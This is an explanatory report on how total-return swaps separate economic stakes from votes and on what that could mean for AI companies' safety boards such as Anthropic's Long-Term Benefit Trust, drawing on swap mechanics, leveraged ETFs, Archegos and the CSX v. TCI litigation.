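# Total-return swaps on AI companies: economic stakes without votes, and their effect on safety boards

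## What a share contains, and what a safety board is

A total-return swap is a contract in which one party receives a share's price change and dividends and pays a financing charge, without owning the share. It lets an investor hold a large financial interest in a company while someone else holds the shares and casts the votes. Banks and investment funds have used these contracts for decades, but they raise an unusual problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies have given some control to people who are supposed to put safety or public benefit ahead of profit when the two conflict. The effect of swaps on those people depends on which rights a share carries and which of those rights they hold.

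### The rights inside a share

A share is a bundle of rights, and they fall into three groups.

Economic rights are the claim on a share's dividends, its sale value and, if the company liquidates, whatever is left for shareholders after it pays its creditors. Anthropic shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). An investor who bought 100 shares at the offer price of $83 and sold them at that closing price made $591 using only economic rights.

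Control rights are the powers to vote, to elect or remove directors and to approve changes to the charter, the founding document that sets out the rights attached to each kind of share. The directors, rather than the shareholders, hire and dismiss the chief executive and make the largest decisions, so the vote on directors usually matters more than any other.

A share also carries legal rights to get information and to go to court. In Delaware, where Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder can inspect certain company records for a proper purpose and can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties. Someone who holds only a contract that tracks the share price has the rights that contract gives against the other party, but none against the company.

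The traditional argument for keeping votes and economic stakes together is that it gives voters good incentives. Shareholders are paid last, so they gain when the company does well and lose when it does badly, which gives them a reason to vote with some care. This assumes that a voter's wealth moves with the share price. The argument fails once a shareholder can keep the vote while someone else takes on the risk, or the reverse.

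A company can itself separate economic rights from votes by creating special classes of share in its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), some of its shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no general vote, while others carry votes but no economic rights. Amazon and Google, two of its largest outside investors, hold non-voting stock.

Private contracts can have a similar effect. Anthropic's suppliers of chips and computing capacity have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that the suppliers' shares do not carry these rights, and that holding such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

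Like a supplier agreement, a total-return swap is a private contract. It is between the swap holder, who receives the share's return, and the dealer, the bank on the other side. Anthropic files its charter publicly and signs its own supplier agreements, but it is not a party to a swap on its stock. The holder and dealer can agree terms without asking the company and, in many cases, without telling it.

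### Stakes without votes, and votes without stakes

Separating money from votes can produce two situations that company lawyers worry about, and each has a name.

Hidden ownership is an economic stake that does not appear in the records of who owns and votes the shares. For example, if a fund takes out swaps on 4% of a company's stock, the swaps do not put the fund on the company's list of shareholders.

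Empty voting is voting shares while having little or no economic stake in them. For example, a shareholder with a million shares could buy a contract that compensates them for any fall in the share price, then vote all million shares at the next annual meeting.

A single swap can leave one party with the economic stake in shares and another with the votes. The dealer usually buys shares, known as hedge shares, to cover what it may owe the swap holder. If their price rises, the dealer owes the swap holder the amount it gains on the shares. If the price falls, the swap holder owes the dealer the amount of its loss. So the swap holder has a stake that may not appear in any ownership record, and the dealer has votes on shares whose price it has little reason to care about.

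A stake without a vote can still be public, though. Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, but the prospectus discloses that it holds roughly 14.6% of the stock. Zinner reports that figure, which predates the sale of some extra shares that diluted it slightly. Concealment and the lack of a vote are separate problems, and disclosure rules can address only the first.

Empty voting, or voting without an economic stake, is not always bad either. A stake can distort a person's judgment on some decisions, and safety boards are based on that idea. The usual complaint about empty voting is that a voter without a stake may not care whether the company prospers, or may even have bet against it and want it to fail.

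### Public benefit corporations and safety boards

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors serve the company and its shareholders, which mostly means pursuing the long-run value of the shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

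The form makes it easier for directors to be cautious. If they delay a product because it might hurt people outside the company, a shareholder will find it hard to argue that they broke their duty by giving up the revenue. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not make a choice that no sensible person would have made.

It is much weaker at making them cautious. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors struck the balance, even though that balance includes their interests. Shareholders can sue if they own at least 2% of the company. If the company trades on an exchange, owning $2 million of its shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's price on 4 December 2026, $2 million was about 17,500 shares. A swap holder owns no shares, so under the plain wording of the rule they could not sue, however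 large the swap.

The form also doesn't change who can elect or remove directors, so investors who tire of a careful board can still replace it with a less careful one. A company that wants to prevent this has to change who picks the directors or give someone else a say over what they do.

In this report, a safety board is any board, trust, foundation or committee given power over an AI company so that safety or public benefit can outweigh profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and generally elect a majority of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

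Such bodies exist because an AI company may reach a step that would make a great deal of money and that it ought not to take. The step might be releasing a model that testing has shown could give real help to someone designing a weapon, when a rival is a few weeks from releasing something similar. Or it might be automating AI research itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic maintains that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Many safety researchers regard that step as among the most dangerous a developer could take. Someone has to be able to refuse it, or at least slow it down, and people whose fortunes rise with the share price are poorly placed to do so.

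Refusing to release a model would be expensive for both companies. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. OpenAI had an operating loss of around $13.5 billion in a single quarter and depends on constantly raising new capital, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. A long delay to a major model would reduce the revenue that helps pay these bills, and would probably lower the valuation at which investors would supply the rest. Directors would feel that pressure even if no investor ever voted against them.

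In this sense, the LTBT is empty voting by design. Its trustees choose directors but have no economic stake in the result, which Anthropic offers as a reason to trust them. Unlike the shareholder with the insured million shares, the trustees have no bet on the company's failure, and their identities and voting powers are publicly known.

Safety boards are named for their purpose, but how well they serve it is disputed. The LTBT does not approve or block individual models, and it influences releases indirectly, through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general, with little that is specific to AI safety, and notes that Anthropic's founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. If he is right, the founders' and employees' votes may need more watching than the trustees'. Because founders and employees own stock, a swap could matter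 more through its effect on them than through its effect on the LTBT.

### Where the two companies stand

Anthropic is now a public company. On 18 November 2026 it priced its shares at $83 for trading on the Nasdaq from the next day, under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing on 20 November, and the gross proceeds of the public offering to about $93.5 billion.

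The price has moved a long way since. On 4 December it reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning in New York, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. The stock joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will then have to hold it. For swaps, the main consequence of the listing is that a dealer can buy hedge shares on any trading day at a public price.

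OpenAI is still private. On 8 June 2026 it confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026). It said then that it had not decided when to go public. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported on 1 December that OpenAI had postponed its plans to go public from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

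The narrower date is somewhat uncertain. It comes from a newspaper report based on six people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising, which has been going badly. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and Radar Digital put the amount already in hand at about $11 billion. OpenAI might hurry to list because it needs the money, or wait for a better price. Until it lists, a dealer can't buy its shares on a public market to cover a swap.

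### Three questions about swaps and safety boards

There seems to be no published work on how total-return swaps affect AI safety boards, so the answers have to come from general finance and company law, applied to these two companies.

- **Can an investor get the stake without the vote?** This is partly about how swaps work and partly about supply: whether a dealer will write one on Anthropic or OpenAI, and whether it can get the shares to cover itself.
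- **Does a swap get round the safety board?** It would do so if it gave someone power over the company that the trust or foundation was meant to hold, or if it moved votes to people whom the company's founding documents never had in mind.
- **Does a swap change how the board behaves?** Directors can keep every formal power and still decide differently, because they worry about the share price, because they need the goodwill of investors who have no votes, or because the people who do have votes have passed their own risk to somebody else.

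## How a total-return swap passes on a share's gains and losses

A total-return swap works much like a loan to buy shares, except that the lender keeps the shares. The swap holder puts up only a fraction of the shares' price, so a modest fall in that price can force a sale.

### One swap from start to finish

Suppose a hedge fund wants the return on 1,000,000 Anthropic shares for 90 days. The fund and the dealer will usually have already signed a master agreement, which covers terms such as what happens if one side defaults. Most often this is the standard form published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body. For each swap, they then agree on the number of shares, the starting price, the financing rate, the payment dates, the margin and the end date.

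Margin is cash or safe securities, such as Treasury bills, that the dealer can keep if the holder fails to pay. The holder posts initial margin as a cushion. The two sides then pass variation margin back and forth as the share price moves, usually every day, so that neither runs up a large debt to the other.

The dealer now buys a million shares as its hedge, which costs $83 million at Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share. The swap holder pays interest on that money, normally at a benchmark rate, such as the overnight rate for borrowing against US Treasury securities, plus a spread that goes to the dealer.

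On each payment date the two sides apply a formula:

Payment to holder = N × (P1 − P0 + D) − N × P0 × (r + s) × t

N is the number of shares, P0 the price at the start of the period, P1 the price at the end, and D any dividend per share. The benchmark rate is r, the spread is s, and t is the length of the period in years. If the result is negative, the holder pays the dealer. In many swaps, P1 then becomes P0 for the next period.

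If the starting price is $83 and the final price is $88.91, the 20 November close that Zinner reports, each share gains $5.91. With no dividend, the dealer owes the holder $5,910,000 on one million shares. At an illustrative financing rate of 5%, for 90 days of a 360-day year, the holder owes the dealer $83,000,000 × 0.05 × 90/360, or $1,037,500. The dealer pays the difference, $4,872,500.

If the initial margin was 20%, or $16.6 million, the hedge fund has made about 29% on the money it put up. The return on margin is the percentage change in the price, less the financing cost, divided by the margin rate, here (7.12% − 1.25%) ÷ 20%. Dividing by 20% multiplies both gains and losses by five. An investor who bought the million shares outright for $83 million would have earned more dollars but only a 7.1% return.

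| Final price | Gain or loss on the shares | Financing charge | Net payment to holder | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $88.91 | +$5,910,000 | $1,037,500 | +$4,872,500 | +29% |
| $83.00 | $0 | $1,037,500 | −$1,037,500 | −6% |
| $62.25 | −$20,750,000 | $1,037,500 | −$21,787,500 | −131% |

The last row is a 25% fall. The holder loses its whole margin and still owes almost $5.2 million.

In practice the dealer would find this out before the 90 days were up. If the price dropped from $83 to $78 in a day, the dealer would ask for $5 million in variation margin, usually due the next day. A holder who can't pay is in default, and the dealer can then end the swap, sell the hedge shares and take what it is owed from the margin. The dealer loses money only if the price falls further than the margin covers before the dealer finishes selling.

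The example's starting price of $83 favors the holder, because hardly anyone could have started a swap at that price. The dealer would have had to buy its hedge shares on the market, where Anthropic opened at $111.50 and ended its first day at $97.17, according to GraniteShares (2026), a company that runs funds on the stock. A million-share swap from the opening price would have needed $22.3 million of margin at 20%. By the close on the second day, at $88.91, the holder would have lost $22.59 million, more than the entire margin, even though investors who had bought in the offering were still 7% ahead.

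### Why dealers hedge, and how a swap ends

A dealer that wrote this swap without buying the shares would be betting against its own client. It would lose $1 million for every dollar the share price rose. Buying the shares removes that bet, and the dealer's income is then the spread. If the spread is half a percentage point of the 5%, the dealer earns $103,750 over the 90 days. That is a reasonable fee for arranging a purchase and carrying some risk that the client defaults, but too little to justify an open-ended bet on Anthropic's share price. Bank capital rules also make unhedged positions expensive.

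Dealers therefore buy shares when clients want long swaps, but not always one for one, because some clients want the opposite position. An investor who expects the price to fall can enter a short swap, paying the dealer for any rise and receiving the amount of any fall. To hedge a short swap, the dealer borrows shares and sells them, charging the client for the cost of borrowing. But if one client is long a million shares and another is short 600,000, the dealer can offset the two positions and needs only 400,000 shares as a hedge. Adding up all the long swaps would therefore overstate the shares, and the votes, that dealers hold.

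A short position is more dangerous than a long one, because a price can rise without limit. An investor who had shorted a million shares at $83 would have been down $41.17 million, about two and a half times a 20% margin, when Anthropic reached its record of $124.17 on 4 December.

Most swaps settle in cash. The dealer sells the hedge shares, and the price it gets usually sets P1. A dealer can easily sell a million Anthropic shares, since the company sold more than a thousand times that number in its offering. But if the position equals several days' trading volume, the dealer's selling pushes the price down, and under the usual terms the holder bears that cost.

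Under physical settlement, the holder pays the starting price at the end and receives the shares. In the example, it would pay $83 million plus financing for stock worth $88.91 million, so its profit is the same, but it now owns the shares and can vote them. A cash-settled swap can also end with the holder owning shares if it uses the cash to buy the dealer's hedge shares, which the dealer no longer needs.

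Each side also depends on the other to pay. When the share price rises, the dealer has to post variation margin, which protects the holder, but the holder may have trouble recovering its initial margin if the dealer fails. Someone who owns the shares outright doesn't face this risk. The dealer needs a client who can meet a margin call when the share price falls sharply, and it may know little about what else that client owes.

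### The funds that hold swaps on Anthropic

Hedge funds seldom publish their swaps, but exchange-traded funds do publish their holdings. Within a week of Anthropic's listing, at least nine such funds from four firms were offering magnified or reversed returns on its stock. Leverage Shares (2026) announced three, which aim for twice the stock's daily move, twice the opposite of that move, and the plain opposite. They started trading on 23 November, as did a pair from Direxion and another from Tradr, each with one fund for twice the daily move and one for twice its opposite. GraniteShares added its own pair two days later.

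The long Leverage Shares fund's holdings list, dated 23 November, had two entries, a swap and a cash balance. The swap covered 388,030 Anthropic shares worth $34,499,747, or $88.91 each, and was worth twice as much as the fund. The list shows the swap at the full value of the shares it tracks, so the cash entry of minus $17.26 million subtracts the half that investors' money did not cover, rather than recording an overdraft. The list included no Anthropic shares, so the fund's investors were exposed to the shares' gains and losses but had no votes.

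To keep its promise of twice the *daily* move, such a fund has to resize its swap every evening. Say it has $100 of assets and a $200 swap, and the stock rises 10%. The fund gains $20 and now has $120, but its swap has grown only to $220, and it needs $240. It adds $20. If the stock falls 10% instead, the fund has $80 and a $180 swap, and it has to cut $20. For a fund with assets A, a target multiple L and a stock return of R on the day, the adjustment is:

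Change in exposure = A × (L² − L) × R

For the long fund, L is 2, so the adjustment is twice A times R. For a fund that promises twice the opposite move, L is −2, so the adjustment is six times A times R. A positive adjustment means buying in both cases, because a short fund that has lost money must shrink its bet. Both kinds of fund therefore buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and their dealers trade hedge shares to match.

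Resizing also makes the funds poor long-term holdings. If a stock rises 10% and then returns to its starting price, a fund with a multiple of 2 loses about 1.8%, and a fund with a multiple of −2 loses about 5.5%. Anthropic's stock climbed steeply during one week, and by 30 November Direxion's long fund had gained 38.08% and its short fund had lost 39.21%. An investor who put equal sums in each would have lost a little over half a percent overall.

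The advertised fees leave out most of the cost of the swaps. Leverage Shares charges 0.75% a year on its long fund, while Tradr charges 1.49%, excluding indirect swap costs, according to EconoTimes' *Tradr Expects Two 2X Anthropic ETFs to Begin Trading Monday* (2026). Direxion's expense cap also excludes swap financing. At the 5% rate from the earlier example, a fund with $100 of assets would pay $10 a year on a $200 swap. If it earned 4.5% on its $100 in Treasury bills, the net cost would be 5.5% of its assets, several times the advertised fee. Someone who holds the fund for a day can bear that cost, but for an investor who wants a large stake in Anthropic for years without a vote, a private swap with no daily resizing, or non-voting stock, would make more sense.

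The funds have attracted traders, though not on the scale of SpaceX's listing in June. Leverage Shares' Anthropic funds traded $472 million in their first week, the most of any issuer, according to Themes ETFs' *ANDD Leads All Week* (2026), a release from the firm's parent. Traders Union's *SpaceX leveraged ETF launches drive $10 billion in first-week trading* reported that the same firm's long SpaceX fund passed $1 billion in daily trading within its first week. Neither figure measures the size of the swaps behind the funds, because the same fund share can change hands many times in a day. The single swap in the Leverage Shares fund covered less than 0.003% of Anthropic's value. The funds are good evidence that dealers will write swaps on the stock, but they are far too small to affect who controls the company.

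### How much exposure dealers will provide

A dealer's main worry with these funds is a sudden fall. Tradr warns in its prospectus that investors could lose everything if Anthropic moves more than 50% against their fund in one day, and Leverage Shares gives a similar warning. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so the dealer would bear at least part of any loss beyond that. If the stock fell 60% before anyone could trade, the swap in the Leverage Shares fund would lose $20.7 million against about $17.25 million of assets, leaving roughly $3.45 million that the fund could not pay.

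A 60% fall in a day is unlikely for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a dealer has only a couple of weeks of Anthropic prices to judge how unlikely. Direxion cautions that public information about Anthropic's operating history is limited. A cautious dealer can ask for more margin, charge a wider spread or cap the total exposure it will provide.

Dealers have refused swaps to leveraged funds before. In November 2024, two funds that promised twice the daily move of MicroStrategy, a software company that had become mainly a holder of bitcoin, could not get all the swaps they wanted. They turned to call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a set date. An option's value changes by only part of the share's move, and that part varies with the share price, so the funds missed their daily targets by more than usual. Option sellers often hedge by buying some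 of the underlying shares, so dealers can still end up holding shares when funds switch to options, but it is harder for outsiders to work out how many.

Some funds spread their swaps across several dealers. Morningstar's *T-Rex 2X Long NVIDIA Daily Target ETF NVDX* lists collateral that the fund had pledged to Clear Street, Cantor, Natixis and Marex, totaling about 22% of its assets. Equibles' *MSFL · GraniteShares 2x Long MSFT Daily ETF ETF* shows that a fund on Microsoft had swaps with BofA Securities and TD Cowen on 30 June 2026. Morningstar's *GraniteShares 2x Long IONQ Daily ETF IONL* shows that a fund on the quantum-computing company IonQ had a swap worth almost twice its assets with Marex alone. Using several dealers makes a client less exposed to any one of them failing or no longer offering swaps, but each dealer then sees only its own part of the client's position.

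### Archegos

That blind spot helped cause the worst swap failure of recent years. Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that invested the personal fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, used total-return swaps with several banks to build large positions in a few companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS and the Chinese search company Baidu. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2022 complaint, the firm had about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of exposure in March 2020, and more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of exposure a year later.

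Much of that growth was self-reinforcing. When Archegos bought swaps, its dealers bought shares to hedge them, which helped push up the share prices. The gains on existing swaps then gave Archegos the margin for new ones. At the peak, a fall of about 22% across the portfolio would have wiped out Archegos's capital.

Credit Suisse had required unusually little collateral from Archegos. It charged initial margin averaging about 7.5% on the swaps, according to an investigation the bank commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The bank also fixed the dollar amount of that margin when each swap began, so the margin covered a smaller fraction of the position's value as share prices rose. The bank's revenue from Archegos was less than $20 million in 2020.

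On Monday 22 March 2021, after its stock had closed at about $100, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares. By Wednesday the stock was at $70. Other Archegos holdings were falling too. On Thursday Credit Suisse called for more than $2.8 billion of margin, which Archegos could not pay. That evening Archegos told its dealers that it still had $120 billion of exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital, so a further fall of about 8% would wipe out its capital. It asked them to hold off while it sold its positions in an orderly way.

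The dealers did not reach a lasting agreement. Each was better off if everyone waited, but each could do even better by selling first. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold billions of dollars of hedge shares on Friday, and ViacomCBS closed that day at about $48. Goldman lost little. Credit Suisse, which was slower, lost about $5.5 billion, and Nomura lost nearly $3 billion. In total, the banks lost more than $10 billion.

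A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, in a case that included evidence that Archegos had misled banks about how concentrated its positions were. An honest client and a stricter dealer would make a repeat less likely. But the forced selling did not depend on fraud. It follows from thin margins, concentrated positions and several dealers who hold the same shares and each want to sell first.

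Forced selling by swap dealers could also follow a safety decision. Suppose Anthropic's directors delayed a major model and the stock fell 10% on the news. Swap holders who had posted little collateral would face margin calls, some would fail to pay, and their dealers would sell the shares they held as hedges, pushing the price down further. The directors would then see a larger drop than the delay alone would have caused, and they might attribute all of it to investors' disapproval of the delay.

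The swaps in the public funds are too small to do this. After a 10% fall, the long Leverage Shares fund would need to cut its exposure by about $3.5 million, a trivial amount for this stock. It would take private swaps on roughly the scale of Archegos's. Archegos's peak exposure was larger than the total value of the shares in Anthropic's public offering at the end of their first day, which was about $110 billion. Such a position would not appear in the funds' holdings lists.

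## Who votes the shares behind a swap, and who must disclose it

A standard swap does not require the dealer to buy the underlying shares. If the dealer buys them as a hedge, it also gets their votes, and the swap holder has no legal say over how it uses them. The dealer can vote as it pleases, not vote, split its votes in proportion to other shareholders' votes, or informally vote the way its client would like.

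Whether and how dealers vote the shares they hold as hedges can decide a close vote. Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, of which dealers hold 10 million as hedges. If the other shareholders cast 48 million votes for a proposal and 42 million against it, the proposal would still fail if the dealers voted all their shares against it.

| What the dealers do | Votes for | Votes against | If it takes a majority of votes cast | If it takes a majority of all shares |
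|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for | 58.0 million | 42.0 million | Passes | Passes |
| Vote against | 48.0 million | 52.0 million | Fails | Fails |
| Abstain | 48.0 million | 42.0 million | Passes | Fails |
| Vote in proportion | 53.3 million | 46.7 million | Passes | Passes |

When a vote requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Delaware companies generally need such a majority to change their charters, but usually elect directors by votes cast. If a safety board's powers are in the charter, dealers who never vote make those powers a little harder for shareholders to remove or strengthen.

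Sometimes the dealer has no vote because it has lent its hedge shares to short sellers for extra income. The short sellers sell the shares, and the buyers get the votes. A dealer that wants to vote has to recall the shares before the record date, when the company fixes the list of who may vote at a meeting.

### How dealers have used their votes

The most detailed public evidence comes from a 2008 lawsuit over CSX, an American railroad, *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*. TCI, a London hedge fund, had taken out swaps on CSX stock with eight dealers and was trying to put its own candidates on the board. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that the dealers had no common policy on voting. Citigroup normally left hedge shares unvoted but admitted it might vote them. UBS sent any client's request about voting to its legal department. Deutsche Bank did not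 prohibit clients from influencing its vote.

Credit Suisse appeared to have a policy of not voting its hedge shares in a contested election if the client had asked for its vote. Kaplan noticed that a client could exploit this apparent safeguard against influence. The client could take out a swap, causing Credit Suisse to buy shares that might otherwise have been voted against the client, and then ask for the bank's vote to make sure nobody voted them. An appeal judge, Ralph Winter, later answered that this helps the client only if the previous owners would have voted the other way, which nobody can know. That is a fair objection to calling it control, though a client facing mostly hostile shareholders would still gain on average.

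Kaplan found no explicit agreement between TCI and any dealer about votes. He thought the dealers' commercial incentives mattered anyway, since a bank that wants more business from activist funds knows how they would like it to vote. The closest case was Deutsche Bank, which held 28.4 million CSX shares against TCI's swaps. Large numbers of CSX shares moved into the bank just before the record date and out again just after it. TCI suggested that the bank wanted to collect a dividend. But when CSX moved its record date, shares moved in and out around the new date too, with no sign that the dividend date had changed. Kaplan said it was a close question whether there was an agreement, and he did not decide it.

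Other dealers have accommodated clients more openly. UBS agreed to "consult" the investment fund Istithmar before voting or selling the Time Warner shares it held to match the fund's position, according to *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007). The paper also cites the UK Takeover Panel, which supervises takeover bids and reported in 2005 that swap holders frequently expected their dealer to make sure shares were available for them to vote or buy.

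All of this evidence is about two decades old, and UBS has since taken over Credit Suisse. It is more useful for showing the range of things dealers may do than for predicting how any of them would vote Anthropic shares today.

### Getting the votes back

A swap holder who doesn't want to depend on the dealer's goodwill can end the swap and buy the hedge shares, even if the contract provided only for cash settlement. The purchase has to settle by the record date. After that date, the holder can usually sell the shares back, start a new swap and still vote at the meeting.

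To do this, the holder has to pay the full price of the shares rather than post margin. In the earlier example of a million Anthropic shares, the holder had posted $16.6 million but would need $88.91 million to buy the shares at the 20 November close. TCI spent about $762 million on the 17.8 million CSX shares it eventually owned outright.

It can also take time, because American antitrust law requires an investor to notify the government before buying a large block of voting shares and then wait, usually for 30 days. Investors who don't want to influence the company are exempt for stakes of up to 10%. The rule doesn't apply to cash-settled swaps, so a holder can build its exposure first and deal with the waiting period later. When TCI filed its notice in March 2007, it had exposure to almost 14% of CSX and owned no shares. Kaplan wrote that once the waiting period was over, moving the hedge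 shares to TCI would take no more than an email.

In *The New Vote Buying* (2006), law professors Hu and Black called this "hidden (morphable) ownership". The stake is hidden because disclosure rules are mostly based on votes, and morphable because the holder can in practice turn it into votes when needed. They treated it as one half of a wider problem they called decoupling. The other half was empty voting.

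Their test compares a person's votes with what they called net economic ownership. In simplified form:

Net economic ownership = shares owned + shares' worth of exposure from swaps and similar contracts

Exposure is positive if a person gains when the share price rises and negative if they lose. A dealer that owns a million hedge shares and owes its client the return on a million shares has a million votes but zero net economic ownership. The client has net economic ownership of a million shares and no votes. Hu and Black also count other assets whose value depends on the company's decisions, such as shares in a merger partner. Google, for instance, owns Anthropic stock and sells competing models, so its overall interest in a decision at Anthropic may differ from its interest as a shareholder.

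Hu and Black accept that decoupling can be useful, for example by helping an outside investor gather enough votes to challenge poor managers whom scattered shareholders would ignore. But they worry that it weakens voters' incentive to make the company more valuable, and that most of it is hidden. They collected more than 25 public examples, some of them only rumors, and could not say how many others there were.

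Their analysis takes shareholder wealth as the company's goal and leaves other people's interests aside, so it can't settle whether the people who choose a safety board should have an economic stake in the company.

### Perry, Fiat and Continental

Perry Corp., an American hedge fund, was a large shareholder in Rubicon, a New Zealand forestry company. New Zealand required anyone with 5% of a company's votes to disclose their holding. In May 2001 Perry sold 31 million Rubicon shares to two dealers and entered into swaps with them on the same number of shares. In June it reported that it was no longer a 5% holder, although its exposure to the share price had not changed. Just over a year later, shortly before a shareholder meeting, Perry ended the swaps, bought the shares back and disclosed that it held 16%.

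Another shareholder challenged Perry's right to vote, and lost. The New Zealand Court of Appeal accepted that the dealers would almost certainly have sold Perry the shares if it wanted them and the dealers still held them. But the court found that this did not give Perry a legal right to the shares, so Perry had nothing to disclose.

Italy's Agnelli family used a swap to keep control of the carmaker Fiat. The family's listed holding company, IFIL, owned just over 30% of Fiat. In September 2005 a group of banks was due to convert a €3 billion loan into new Fiat shares, which would have cut IFIL's stake to about 22%. If IFIL had then bought shares to get back above 30%, Italian law could have forced it to bid for the whole company.

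In April, however, another family company, Exor, had taken out a cash-settled swap on about 90 million Fiat shares with Merrill Lynch. In September the two changed the contract so that Merrill would deliver shares. Exor sold 82.25 million of them, about 7.5% of the enlarged company, to IFIL on the day of the conversion. IFIL kept its stake just above 30% and made no bid. In August the family's companies had told the market that they had not started any initiative in response to the coming conversion. Italy's securities regulator later fined them for misleading investors.

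The largest of these positions was in Germany, where Schaeffler, a family-owned maker of bearings, announced a bid in July 2008 for Continental, a much larger tire and car-parts company. Schaeffler owned just under 3% of Continental's shares and had contracts for the delivery of just under 5% more, both slightly below the reporting thresholds. It also had cash-settled swaps with Merrill Lynch on about 28%, which it did not have to report at all. Merrill spread the hedging among other banks, so that none of them had to report a large holding either.

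Continental's managers therefore learned of a position of about 36% too late to do much about it. They complained to the German regulator, which found no breach of the disclosure rules. In August Continental accepted a higher offer of €75 a share, in return for a promise that Schaeffler would keep its stake below 50% for four years. The offer closed in mid-September, as Lehman Brothers collapsed. So many Continental shareholders sold that Schaeffler ended up with about 90% of the shares, counting those it placed with banks, and with debts that nearly ruined it.

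In all three cases the dealers were willing to hand over the shares. In 2006, however, the American hedge fund Pershing Square could not get the shares it needed to vote against an offer by the retailer Sears Holdings to buy out the minority shareholders of Sears Canada. Pershing Square had replaced its shares with swaps from SunTrust, a bank. SunTrust had hedged with swaps from the Bank of Nova Scotia, which held actual shares but then took a job managing the Sears offer. The offer failed only because Ontario's securities regulator found that Sears had revised it to suit the tax planning of two banks, and stopped those banks from voting.

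So a swap holder can usually expect to recover votes, but not when the dealer has a better-paying client on the other side. Recovered votes also carry only the powers of their shares, so at a company where a trust elects most of the directors, they would give the holder less influence than they did at Continental.

### CSX v. TCI

American judges have looked at hidden ownership most closely in the CSX case. TCI began with swaps on 1.4 million CSX shares on 20 October 2006. At an investor conference that November, a TCI partner told CSX that the fund could turn its swaps into shares at any time. The swaps covered 8.8% of the company by the end of the year and 13.6% by mid-February 2007. TCI kept each of its eight dealers below 5%, because a dealer with more would have had to report its holding.

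TCI wanted CSX to change its policies and, if necessary, its managers. When CSX resisted, TCI began in April 2007 to replace some of its swaps with shares. In the autumn it moved nearly all the remaining swaps to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. TCI's head, Christopher Hohn, conceded that it did so partly because of how those banks were likely to vote their hedge shares. In December TCI and another fund, 3G, finally reported that they were acting together. They owned 8.3% of the shares between them, and TCI had swaps on about 11% more. They then nominated candidates for five of the twelve board seats.

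CSX sued, arguing that the funds should have reported much earlier. Under American securities rules, an investor is a "beneficial owner" of shares if it has or shares the power to vote or sell them. Under a separate rule, an investor that uses a contract to avoid becoming a beneficial owner, as part of a scheme to evade reporting, must report as though it owned the shares.

In June 2008 Kaplan ruled against the funds under the evasion rule. TCI's finance chief had told its board that one reason for using swaps was "the ability to purchase without disclosure to the market or the company". Kaplan also saw substantial reasons to think that TCI had power over the hedge shares, but he left that question open because he did not need to settle it. The dealers had bought almost exactly as many shares as each swap covered, on the day of the swap or the day after, and had sold them when the swap ended.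 Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the reporting rules again. He concluded that he could not stop them from voting under existing precedent, and they won seats on the company's board.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took three years to decide the appeal in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011). Its three judges disagreed about when a swap holder counts as an owner, so the court left that question undecided. It canceled Kaplan's order and asked him to look again at whether the two funds had formed a group to buy the shares they owned outright. It agreed that the funds could vote, since shareholders had known about their stakes for six months before the meeting. The judges did not say what should happen if the disclosure comes too late for shareholders to use it.

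Winter wrote separately that a cash-settled swap does not by itself make its holder the owner of the hedge shares. He argued that TCI could predict what the dealers would do but could not direct them. Similarly, a newspaper columnist whose tips reliably move investors to buy a stock does not own the shares they buy. He would have counted the shares as the holder's only if the holder and dealer had an agreement or understanding about buying, selling or voting them. He also thought swaps were a poor way to take control, because the investor pays for the swaps and then still has to buy the shares at the market price.

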